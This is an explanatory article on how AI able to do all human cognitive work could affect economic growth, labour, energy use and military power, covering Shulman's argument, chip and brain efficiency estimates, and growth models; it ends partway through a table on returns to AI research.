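# Economic growth, labour and military power if AI can do human cognitive work

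## The supposition and the argument built on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that skilled people do, at comparable quality. As of late 2026, no system fits that description, but researchers already disagree about what would follow if one did. Labour is the one major economic input that nobody can manufacture. It grows slowly, through births, schooling and migration. If machines could think as well as engineers, doctors and managers, and the hardware that runs them became cheap and energy-efficient, firms could make workers much as they make trucks. Some researchers infer that world output could then double within months and that the first country to reach that point could leave its rivals defenceless, though most forecasters of economic growth have not expected anything like this.

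### What the supposition contains

The argument assumes full cognitive substitution, which means that AI can replace people in every cognitive task, including management and research, at lower cost. This is a stronger assumption than AGI. The definition includes cost because few customers would buy an AI that matched a surgeon's judgement but cost more per hour than the surgeon earns. It covers every task because if even a few essential ones still needed people, the rest of the work would be delayed until those were done, and the number of people would continue to limit what the economy can produce.

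Much talk about AI and the economy supposes only that AI will assist workers or automate some of their tasks. Assistance may make each worker far more productive, but every process still needs a person. Automating some tasks takes the person out of part of the work, and the gain can be surprisingly small. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview, Shulman, an independent researcher, gives the example of people who once worked as "computers", doing sums by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but nobody earns billions of times those clerks' wages, because extra sums were worth less and less while the other things an economy needs did not keep up.

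AI that thinks but cannot act physically is harder to distinguish from full cognitive substitution, which concerns only cognitive work. Such an AI could run a construction firm and design its buildings, but people would still have to pour the concrete. Shulman extends the argument to physical work by arguing that robots are held back today by a lack of smart, efficient controllers. Controlling a body is cognitive work, so an AI that can do all cognitive work could supply those controllers. Someone who doubts the claim about robots can still accept the supposition, but will end up with an economy in which cognitive work is almost free and physical labour is expensive.

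### Growth today, and why people limit it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the total for all countries. Real growth is growth in output after adjusting for price changes. Doubling time is another way to express a growth rate. Output doubles in a little over 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in about two years and eight months at 30%.

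Economists explain output by capital, labour and technology. Capital is the equipment, factories and other made things that help to produce more, labour is the work people do, and technology determines how much the two produce together. A society can build up capital by setting aside part of this year's output to have more machines next year, but adding machines alone produces limited growth. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks the reader to imagine adding machine after machine while the number of workers stays fixed. Eventually the workers are fully occupied with the machines they already run, and another one adds very little, which economists call diminishing returns.

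Compute is computing capacity, which engineers measure in operations per second for a chip and in total operations for a task. Developers use it first for training, which produces a model, and then for inference, which is running the model to do work. The cost of inference is the closest equivalent to a wage, because a buyer pays it for every hour the model works. Training is more like an education, except that one training run serves every copy of the model.

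World output now grows by about 3% a year. Income per head in the most advanced economies has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, and the rest comes from population growth and poorer countries catching up. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, puts growth at 5%, with output doubling every 15 years. On that baseline the jump to 30% is sixfold instead of tenfold, which hardly changes the argument. Davidson thinks growth does not speed up because the supply of people limits it. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Since then, the supply of workers to run machines and researchers to improve them has held growth back. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, but income per head has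 grown only at a steady rate, which Davidson attributes to ideas getting harder to find. He thinks stagnation is quite plausible as population growth slows.

Davidson also concluded, in a report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", though the economists in the survey he consulted gave it very little chance. His report is the source of the usual threshold for explosive growth, which is growth in world output of at least 30% a year. The number is a convention. It is about ten times today's rate and the top of the 20–30% range that his colleague Ajeya Cotra had used to define "transformative" AI. Even growth of 10% a year would double world output about every seven years and would be unlike anything on record for the world as a whole.

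### The argument in six premises

Davidson's report deals with growth. Shulman's interview is the fullest statement of the whole argument, which runs from the price of machine thinking to the military balance and the time governments have left. The argument has six premises.

1. Machine cognition becomes cheap. Chips and electricity deliver an hour of expert thinking for a small fraction of an expert's wage, something Shulman believes physics allows because the human brain runs on about 20 watts.
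2. Labour then accumulates like capital. Whoever wants more workers buys more chips out of this year's output, and those workers help to produce next year's.
3. Robots and factories can copy themselves quickly. AI controls the robots, the robots build factories, and the factories turn out chips, robots and parts for more factories. Shulman expects the doubling time of this whole stock to fall well below a year.
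4. No bottleneck stops this early. A bottleneck is a task or input that AI cannot expand and that therefore limits total output. Shulman expects growth to continue until it runs into natural limits such as sunlight, metals and the heat that the Earth can shed, all of them far above present use.
5. The state that leads gains power out of proportion to its lead. When economies grow by 3% a year, a year's head start is worth 3% of output. When they double every year it is worth a second economy of the same size, and Shulman thinks that a rival one or two years behind might have no defence at all.
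6. The time for policy to respond is short. Governments that want to know where the world's AI chips are, or to bind one another by treaty, need years to build the machinery, and AI software might by then be doubling its capabilities every few months.

Some of the premises are weaker than others, and some can fail without defeating the rest. Shulman sees AI raising output in two ways. A large supply of cheap research would speed up invention, and the number of human workers would no longer limit the expansion of factories. If robots turn out to be slow to build, faster invention could still raise growth a good deal without making it explosive. Premise 5 might also hold under slower growth, if a lead in software or weapons design mattered enough by itself. Premise 6 depends above all on the pace of change. Shulman contrasts AI going from a small part of economic and scientific activity to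 nearly all of it over 20 years with the same change over two.

If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%. The true figure should be higher because the premises are not independent. AI that speeds up research would also help to cut the cost of chips and improve robots. Shulman called it "more likely than not" that a transition of broadly this kind would begin within 20 years. He was less sure whether better software alone would set off the acceleration or whether it would also take many more chips.

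### How far AI had come by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that they cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend looks more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*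 (Fithian, 2026) found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the original chart showed a doubling every four months, and exponential gains continue on some capabilities, while tasks that call for judgement lag behind coding. METR staff also asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful.

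Work inside AI companies is messier than the tasks in METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An agent that fails half the time needs a supervisor, so the length of task it can complete with 80% success is a better guide to whether it can replace a worker. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts that length at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. On METR's chart,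 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, had already reached four hours at 80% success. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. The gap is larger than that, since Naam finds current estimates based on the benchmark 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Models also fail for reasons other than a lack of raw ability. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a new OpenAI model that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. So the systems of late 2026 assist workers and automate some tasks, including a few long ones, but they are well short of replacing people in every cognitive task.

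### When forecasters expect AGI

The evidence that moved forecasts most in late 2026 came from Anthropic alone. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers stayed in control and used the models largely as assistants. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists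 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, seems to be coming in 2027 after all. He is one of several alarmed people quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Shulman's 20 years, counted from 2024, end in 2044. In 2021, Davidson reported Cotra's estimates of the chance of transformative AI, about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100, and found them broadly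 consistent with surveys of AI experts. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

These dates differ partly because they refer to different events. AI that automates AI research might not be able to run a hospital, and Zvi distinguishes it from AI that can do all digital tasks. Even AI that can do all digital tasks would not fully substitute for human cognitive work if it cost more than the people it replaced. The earliest dates also come from a small group whose premises, Mother Jones notes, are still hotly contested. The consensus within that group is that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

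Much depends on whether AI performance improves as fast in real work as on benchmarks. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold gap between the two is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But he finds in OpenAI's records that the length of task agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than that from June to October.

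## What machine thinking costs in chips and energy

Shulman's first premise is that machine cognition will become cheap. He bases this on the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is a fifth of a cent of electricity per hour, for work that can sell for $100 an hour or more. How close machines are to this efficiency depends on how much computation the brain performs, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

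### The brain as a yardstick

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many floating-point operations (additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of two numbers) a computer would need to do each second to match the brain's performance. The method he trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another method scales up from software that imitates part of the brain, such as the visual cortex. He gives it less weight, partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing. A third method sets an upper bound using the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would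 be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

These figures assume the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. They estimate how much computing power would be enough, but good software might need much less, because the brain's way of doing a task need not be the most efficient. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training. He found no consensus among neuroscientists and suspects that his choice of experts favoured the lower numbers.

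The H100, a data-centre chip that sold for about $30,000 in 2023, is the usual machine for comparison. Its designer, NVIDIA, lists it at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, at up to 700 watts. That speed assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the figure without this shortcut, 989 trillion, or about 10¹⁵. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 does about as much computation as a brain and draws up to 35 times the power.

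The equipment around the chip also draws power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the rest of the server multiplies the power draw by 1.53, networking and other computing equipment by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4. The total at peak load is therefore 2.44 times the chip's own draw. *How much electricity does AI consume?*, by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, gives a lower overhead, with chips using 50–60% of the energy in the largest data centres. The table below uses Epoch AI's figure, spreads the price of the H100 over five years of constant use, and assumes electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

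| Operations a second needed | H100s | Power with overhead | Multiple of the brain's 20 watts | Chip and electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 17 watts | 0.85 | under 1 cent |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.7 kilowatts | 85 | 86 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 171 kilowatts | about 8,500 | $86 |

The costs leave out servers, networks and buildings, so at the top of the range a machine mind running on H100s would cost about as much as a professional who earns $100 an hour. At the central estimate, it would cost about a hundredth as much. Electricity makes up only 17 of the 86 cents, so chip prices currently matter far more than electricity prices.

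A machine mind needs memory as well as processing speed. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose connection strengths alone would have filled 10,000 terabytes, the memory of 125,000 H100s. AI need not copy the brain in that detail, but a chip's arithmetic units sit idle if its memory is too small or too slow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman concedes that an H100 has less memory than a brain and suggests pooling the memory of many chips. A thousand chips together can hold one very large model and run it thousands of times as often as a single brain could think. This keeps the cost per thought low if there is enough work to keep the whole cluster busy. A hospital that wanted a single machine doctor would have to rent time on a cluster shared with many other customers.

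Existing chatbots provide a rough check on these estimates. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 10¹⁴ operations and 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, with the energy figure including a share of what was used to develop the model. By Carlsmith's central estimate, those operations equal a tenth of a second of a brain's work. Yet 0.6 watt-hours would run a brain for nearly two minutes, about as long as a person might take to type the reply. At the H100's rated efficiency, the same operations would need only 0.02 watt-hours, so most of the energy goes to development, overhead and chips running well below their rated speed. Agents use much more energy than chatbots because they read far more. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would use almost 40 watt-hours to process about 200 pages of text,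 enough to run a brain for about two hours.

### How much more efficient chips can become

Engineers measure a chip's energy efficiency in operations per joule, and one watt is one joule per second. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ per joule, about 35 times as many. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of the leading chips doubles every two years, while an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three years. Closing the gap takes a little over five doublings, so at those rates, counting from 2023, AI chips would match the brain's efficiency between about 2033 and 2038.

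Ho and colleagues asked how long such progress can last in conventional chips. Nearly all the energy these chips lose goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The Landauer limit sets the minimum energy for each switch, but storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much, and a simple multiplication of two 4-bit numbers switches at least 30 transistors and possibly 3,000. Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so gains of 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both plausible.

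A 200-fold gain would deliver 10¹⁵ operations a second for 3.4 watts before overhead, but a 40-fold gain would only just match the brain. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the machine would still need about 340 watts after a 200-fold gain, 17 times the brain's power. Shulman's figure of 20 watts is therefore plausible but not assured. The estimate excludes reversible computing, which would recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. These differences in power matter little for the comparison with wages, since 340 watts costs about three and a half cents an hour, but they matter once energy becomes scarce.

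### The price of a completed task

Customers buy inference by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. Strong models still cost more. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) lists peak rates of $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese competitor.

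Part of the decline comes from better chips. NVIDIA cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which a million tokens from the same open model cost 9 cents on an H100 and 2 cents on its successor, the B200. But the two chips ran different software, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference.

At GPT-6 Sol's rates, $100, about the price of an hour of expert work, buys ten million tokens of output, or roughly 7.5 million words. But input is also charged for, and most of what an agent reads is text it has already read. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens of notes and files at each of 500 steps takes in 50 million tokens, which cost $100 at the full rate or $10 at the discounted rate for text the model has recently processed. *WorkFactory* (2026) therefore estimates the cost of professional tasks from the tokens each attempt used, with an allowance for such discounts. Even these calculations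 tend to be incomplete. *PCF All The Way Down* excludes charges for web searches, and *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* excludes the fees for the model that judged the results.

The rate at which costs fall also depends on whether one counts tokens or tasks. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that models used on benchmarks by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Earlier work by Cottier and colleagues had found that token prices at a given score fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their later period and larger sample, and partly to newer models writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens and so offsets some of the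 fall in token prices.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The price of an established ability falls quickly, but the latest abilities are getting more expensive, so the first AI that can do an expert's job might cost more than the expert. If it cost ten times as much, and its price then fell five- to tenfold a year, it would reach the expert's wage after 12 to 17 months. This estimate is extrapolated from exam questions and coding problems, and the coding evidence is thin, with only 21 price points. Some of the fall in price also comes from stiffer competition, which can lower prices only until profit margins run out. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

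Failed attempts cost money too. OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. If each attempt uses $20 of tokens and a professional on $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it, each attempt costs $45 and each success about $98, compared with $300 for three hours of the professional's own time. Even if tokens were free, each success would still cost about $54 in human checking. That cost disappears only if AI can do the checking as well, as full cognitive substitution assumes.

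### Checking Shulman's energy budget

Shulman estimates how many machines the Earth could support if they matched the brain's efficiency and energy were the only limit on their number. The planet intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight (he rounds this to 2 × 10¹⁷). Harvesting 5% to 10% of the unrounded figure and dividing it among 8 billion people would give each person between 1.1 and 2.1 million watts. He uses a million, which would run 50,000 brain-equivalents per person at 20 watts each.

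Each brain-equivalent could work all 8,760 hours of the year, since machines do not sleep. At $100 an hour, one would do $876,000 worth of work a year, and 50,000 would do about $44 billion worth. Shulman says "more than $50 billion", apparently because he rounds $876,000 up to nearly a million. The error matters little because the other inputs are so rough. He also assumes 10,000 human-sized robots per person, which at 100 watts each would use a million watts by themselves. There would be enough power for both the brain-equivalents and the robots only near the upper end of his range, with little left over for factories or mines.

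The assumption of 20 watts matters much more. On H100s, with data-centre overhead, a million watts would run about 590 brain-equivalents at Carlsmith's central estimate and about six at the top of his range. With the same overhead and central estimate, it would run about 120,000 on chips at the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional designs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. If they had all used H100s, they could have run about 18 million brain-equivalents at Carlsmith's central estimate, compared with 8 billion people. Shulman similarly argues that computers have not yet sped up growth because their total capacity is still small compared with that of human brains.

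Supplying a million watts per person from solar panels would take about 40% of the Earth's surface, which is more than all the land. A square metre of the surface receives an average of around 185 watts of sunlight over the year, and a panel that converts 20% of it delivers 37 watts, so each person would need 27,000 square metres of panels. Panels twice as efficient would halve the area. Shulman assumes very efficient panels and points out that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, so much of this industry would probably float. How long panels take to generate the energy used to make them affects how fast the system could grow, but not its final size.

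The dollar figure is much less reliable than the physical one. At $44 billion per person, the total for 8 billion people would be about three million times what the world now produces in a year, and nobody would have the income to pay for it. A wage of $100 an hour reflects the value of one more hour of expert work while such hours are scarce. People would give their first few assistants the most valuable jobs and have only trivial ones left for the 50,000th. By the same logic, human wages might fall.

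Shulman says that doubling the amount of compute has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. If total value V follows the same pattern as quantity Q grows, V is proportional to Q^(1/5), and 50,000 brain-equivalents are worth only about nine times as much as one. Their value would be just under $8 million a year per person instead of $44 billion. With an exponent of one half, it would be about $200 million. Shulman expects the exponent to rise to one or beyond as computers take over more kinds of work. Even then, an economy that had used up its sunlight would run short of energy and materials, and the owners of those resources would collect much of the value.

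### The limit set by waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. According to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, the Earth's capacity to shed this heat is the physical limit hardest to engineer around. The Earth's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so releasing 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear power would add about 20 watts per square metre, compared with about 4 from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to warm the planet by roughly 3°C. Scaling linearly from that figure gives about 15°C, though a linear rule is unreliable so far outside the range that scientists have studied. If the 10¹⁶ watts were electricity rather than heat, the warming would be greater still, because present reactors release about three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

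If governments limited heating to what one doubling of carbon dioxide causes, nuclear plants could release about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 250,000 watts per person. If a third of that became electricity, each person could run about 4,000 brain-equivalents at 20 watts each. That is less than a tenth of Shulman's number, but still large. The heat limit is 100 to 200 times the world's present energy use, or about seven doublings away. Reaching it would take well over a century at today's growth rates, but about seven years for an industrial system that doubled every year.

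Solar power has an advantage here because it mostly uses energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel turns part of the sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat in a data centre, so the total heat stays about the same. Panels do add heat when they absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected back into space. Bright desert sand reflects about a third of sunlight and a dark panel perhaps a tenth, so a panel in the desert can add as much heat as it delivers in electricity. Open ocean is already dark, so panels there would add very little heat.

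Chips could also run in space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat, and data is easy to send back to Earth.

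## How output grows when labour can be manufactured

Cheap AI would lower the cost of almost all desk work, but a single fall in costs raises output only once. Growth stays high only if the economy can keep turning part of its output into more workers. Simple economic models of this process show how fast growth could become and what that speed depends on.

### Why adding machines is not enough today

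A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from given inputs. A common textbook version is Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The exponents match how income is divided in many countries, with roughly a third going to the owners of capital and two-thirds to workers. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by only 26%. Raising output by another 26% requires doubling capital again, which takes twice as much new capital as the first doubling.

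Machines also wear out. Suppose a country invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and starts with capital worth three years' output. Investment at first adds 8.3% a year to the capital stock, so after wear the stock grows by 3.3%. As it grows, diminishing returns lower the output per machine. Once capital is worth five years' output, replacing worn-out machines takes all of the country's investment, and growth stops. Output ends up only 29% higher than at the start.

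Rich countries have kept growing because technology makes each worker more productive. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) cite evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is no higher than 1. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. They therefore ask whether AI could make machines a close enough substitute for people that accumulating machines alone would drive growth.

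### When machines do the work

In their simplest case, machines replace workers completely. Each machine adds the same amount, A, to yearly output, however many machines there already are. Once machines far outnumber people, human work hardly affects the total, and output is A × K. If society invests a share s of its output and a share d of its capital wears out, capital grows each year by sAK − dK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

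growth = sA − d

Output is proportional to capital, so it also grows at this rate. Growth no longer slows as machines accumulate, because each new machine comes with the labour needed to run it.

| Share of output invested (s) | Output per unit of capital (A) | Yearly wear (d) | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 50% | 1/3 | 5% | 11.7% | 6 years |
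| 25% | 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 years |
| 50% | 1 | 10% | 40% | 2 years |

The top row uses the same numbers as the country whose growth stopped. Growth now continues indefinitely, but at about the world economy's current rate. Full substitution therefore does not guarantee explosive growth. For growth to be explosive, a large share of output must go into new machines, and those machines must soon produce as much as they cost. With 10% wear, growth reaches 30% only if sA is at least 40%.

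A is also the yearly return on a machine before wear. When A is 1, a machine earns back its price in a year, a return of 100%, compared with about 11% for capital that is worth three years' output and receives a third of income. Trammell and Korinek note that such high returns could raise or lower saving. People who expect to be much richer might spend more now, but income would shift towards owners of capital, who save more than people who live on wages. They show that if A keeps rising, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from speeding up, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption.

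Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for explosive growth. In their model, workers and equipment produce output, investment is split between AI workers and equipment, and technology does not improve. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, they put the cost at about $15,000, which implies a required saving rate of 20%. Western countries have saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

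This result depends heavily on the price of hardware and how long it lasts. At $30,000 per worker, the 2023 price of an H100, the required saving rate rises to about 32%. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that yearly wear is far below 30%. If chips and other equipment lost 20% of their value each year, as they would over a five-year life, the required saving rate would be about 33% at the original hardware price and 54% at $30,000 per worker. At the top of Carlsmith's range, where it takes 100 H100s to do one worker's job, no saving rate would be high enough. With 2023 chips, then, even software as efficient as the brain might not have produced explosive growth by this route. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he put at 40%.

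Automation could also reach the production of machines before it reaches the production of all consumer goods. In a variant that Trammell and Korinek discuss, AI and robots replace people in making machines, but consumer goods still require both machines and people, combined as in the textbook production formula. If the stock of machines grew explosively, at 40% a year, consumption would grow by about 12% a year, which is much slower but still several times the rate households are used to.

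Land and other natural resources cannot be manufactured, so they bring back diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income below 5% today. If the share stayed at 5% and technology improved by 1% a year, their formula gives long-run growth of 20% a year in a fully automated economy, compared with 1.5% when capital gets a third of income. Without improvements in technology, growth would eventually stop, even with full automation.

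### What more researchers add

Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own equipment, but it can use the same design as the first. An economy that doubled its workers and equipment could therefore double its output with the designs it already had. If it also doubled its research, it would get better designs and more than double its output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

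Semi-endogenous growth models combine this effect with the fact that ideas get harder to find, so long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is a reasonable explanation of why growth accelerated in earlier centuries and why it has not accelerated since population stopped rising with income. An AI workforce would restore the older pattern because the economy could again turn output into researchers.

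Growth then accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which output rises when every input that can be accumulated grows by 1%, with technology fixed. The second is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort grows by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the second at about 0.32, based on a study of the United States. Today only capital accumulates readily, and 1% more capital raises output by about a third of a percent, so the sum is about 0.65. If AI made it possible to accumulate labour too, the sum would be up to 1.32, and doubling all the inputs would eventually multiply output by about two and a half. Even if 5% of income went to natural resources, which cannot be accumulated, the sum would be 1.27.

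That leaves a wide margin, which is why these models so often predict explosive growth. But the evidence for that margin comes from a period in which research effort never grew by anything like 30% a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against extending the models so far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. They also note that some economic historians attribute growth mainly to institutions such as courts and property rights. If those historians are right, a larger workforce might raise output less than the models predict.

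Besides increasing returns and the rapid growth of the AI workforce, they identify a third possible cause of explosive growth. If AI took over many tasks within a few years, output could jump to a higher level, and growth would be very fast during the jump even if it slowed afterwards. They weigh these arguments against nine objections, including regulation and scarce inputs, and conclude, without much confidence, that widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

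Economists modelled automated research before today's AI systems existed. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest form of automation and found that it could raise growth permanently or even produce a singularity, a date at which output or technology in the model becomes infinite. Any such model must stop being accurate before that date. They also found that growth can stay modest even when almost everything is automated, if the few remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in economic data, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. In 2021 he concluded that a singularity was not near, though such tests can only detect a change that has already begun to affect the whole economy.

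Trammell and Korinek's survey finds that automating production is enough by itself to raise growth dramatically in nearly all the models it covers. Automating research, the focus of most public discussion, has less certain effects on its own because new ideas still reach the economy through workers and equipment. Combining the two produces the strongest results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another's tools while higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result shows that weak links between sectors can have a large combined effect, but a simple simulation is poor evidence for the date.

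Data may strengthen the effect of capital in a similar way. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns tasks from records of people and machines doing them. More production yields more data, which makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. With a fixed amount of capital, this process is slow in the long run, and people keep a shrinking set of tasks for a long time because scarce computing capacity is worth more elsewhere. If capital grows but the list of automated tasks is fixed, the diminishing returns described above set in, provided the remaining tasks are essential. When both capital and data accumulate, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, even if additional data is worth steadily less and equipment wears out quickly. This result depends partly on the assumption that data, unlike equipment, does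 not wear out, which is a strong assumption for fields in which products and methods change every few years.

### AI that improves AI

Automated researchers could have their fastest effect in AI research, because a better program can replace the old one on the same chips almost at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading AI company's computing capacity could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than present systems. Chan has more than 20 co-authors, including academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

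A larger research workforce does not make progress accelerate if ideas get harder to find just as quickly. Economists describe this balance with the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, each doubling of efficiency means the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

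Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 1, the total amount of research has to double before efficiency doubles again. That takes twice as much work as the previous doubling, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes the same time. If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple, and each doubling of efficiency needs four times as much work as the one before and takes twice as long. If r is 2, the total has to rise by only 41%, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last.

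In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects published estimates of r and adds his own. The last column shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take compared with the previous one, if the central estimate were right and r stayed constant.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range | Time compared with previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
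| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% |
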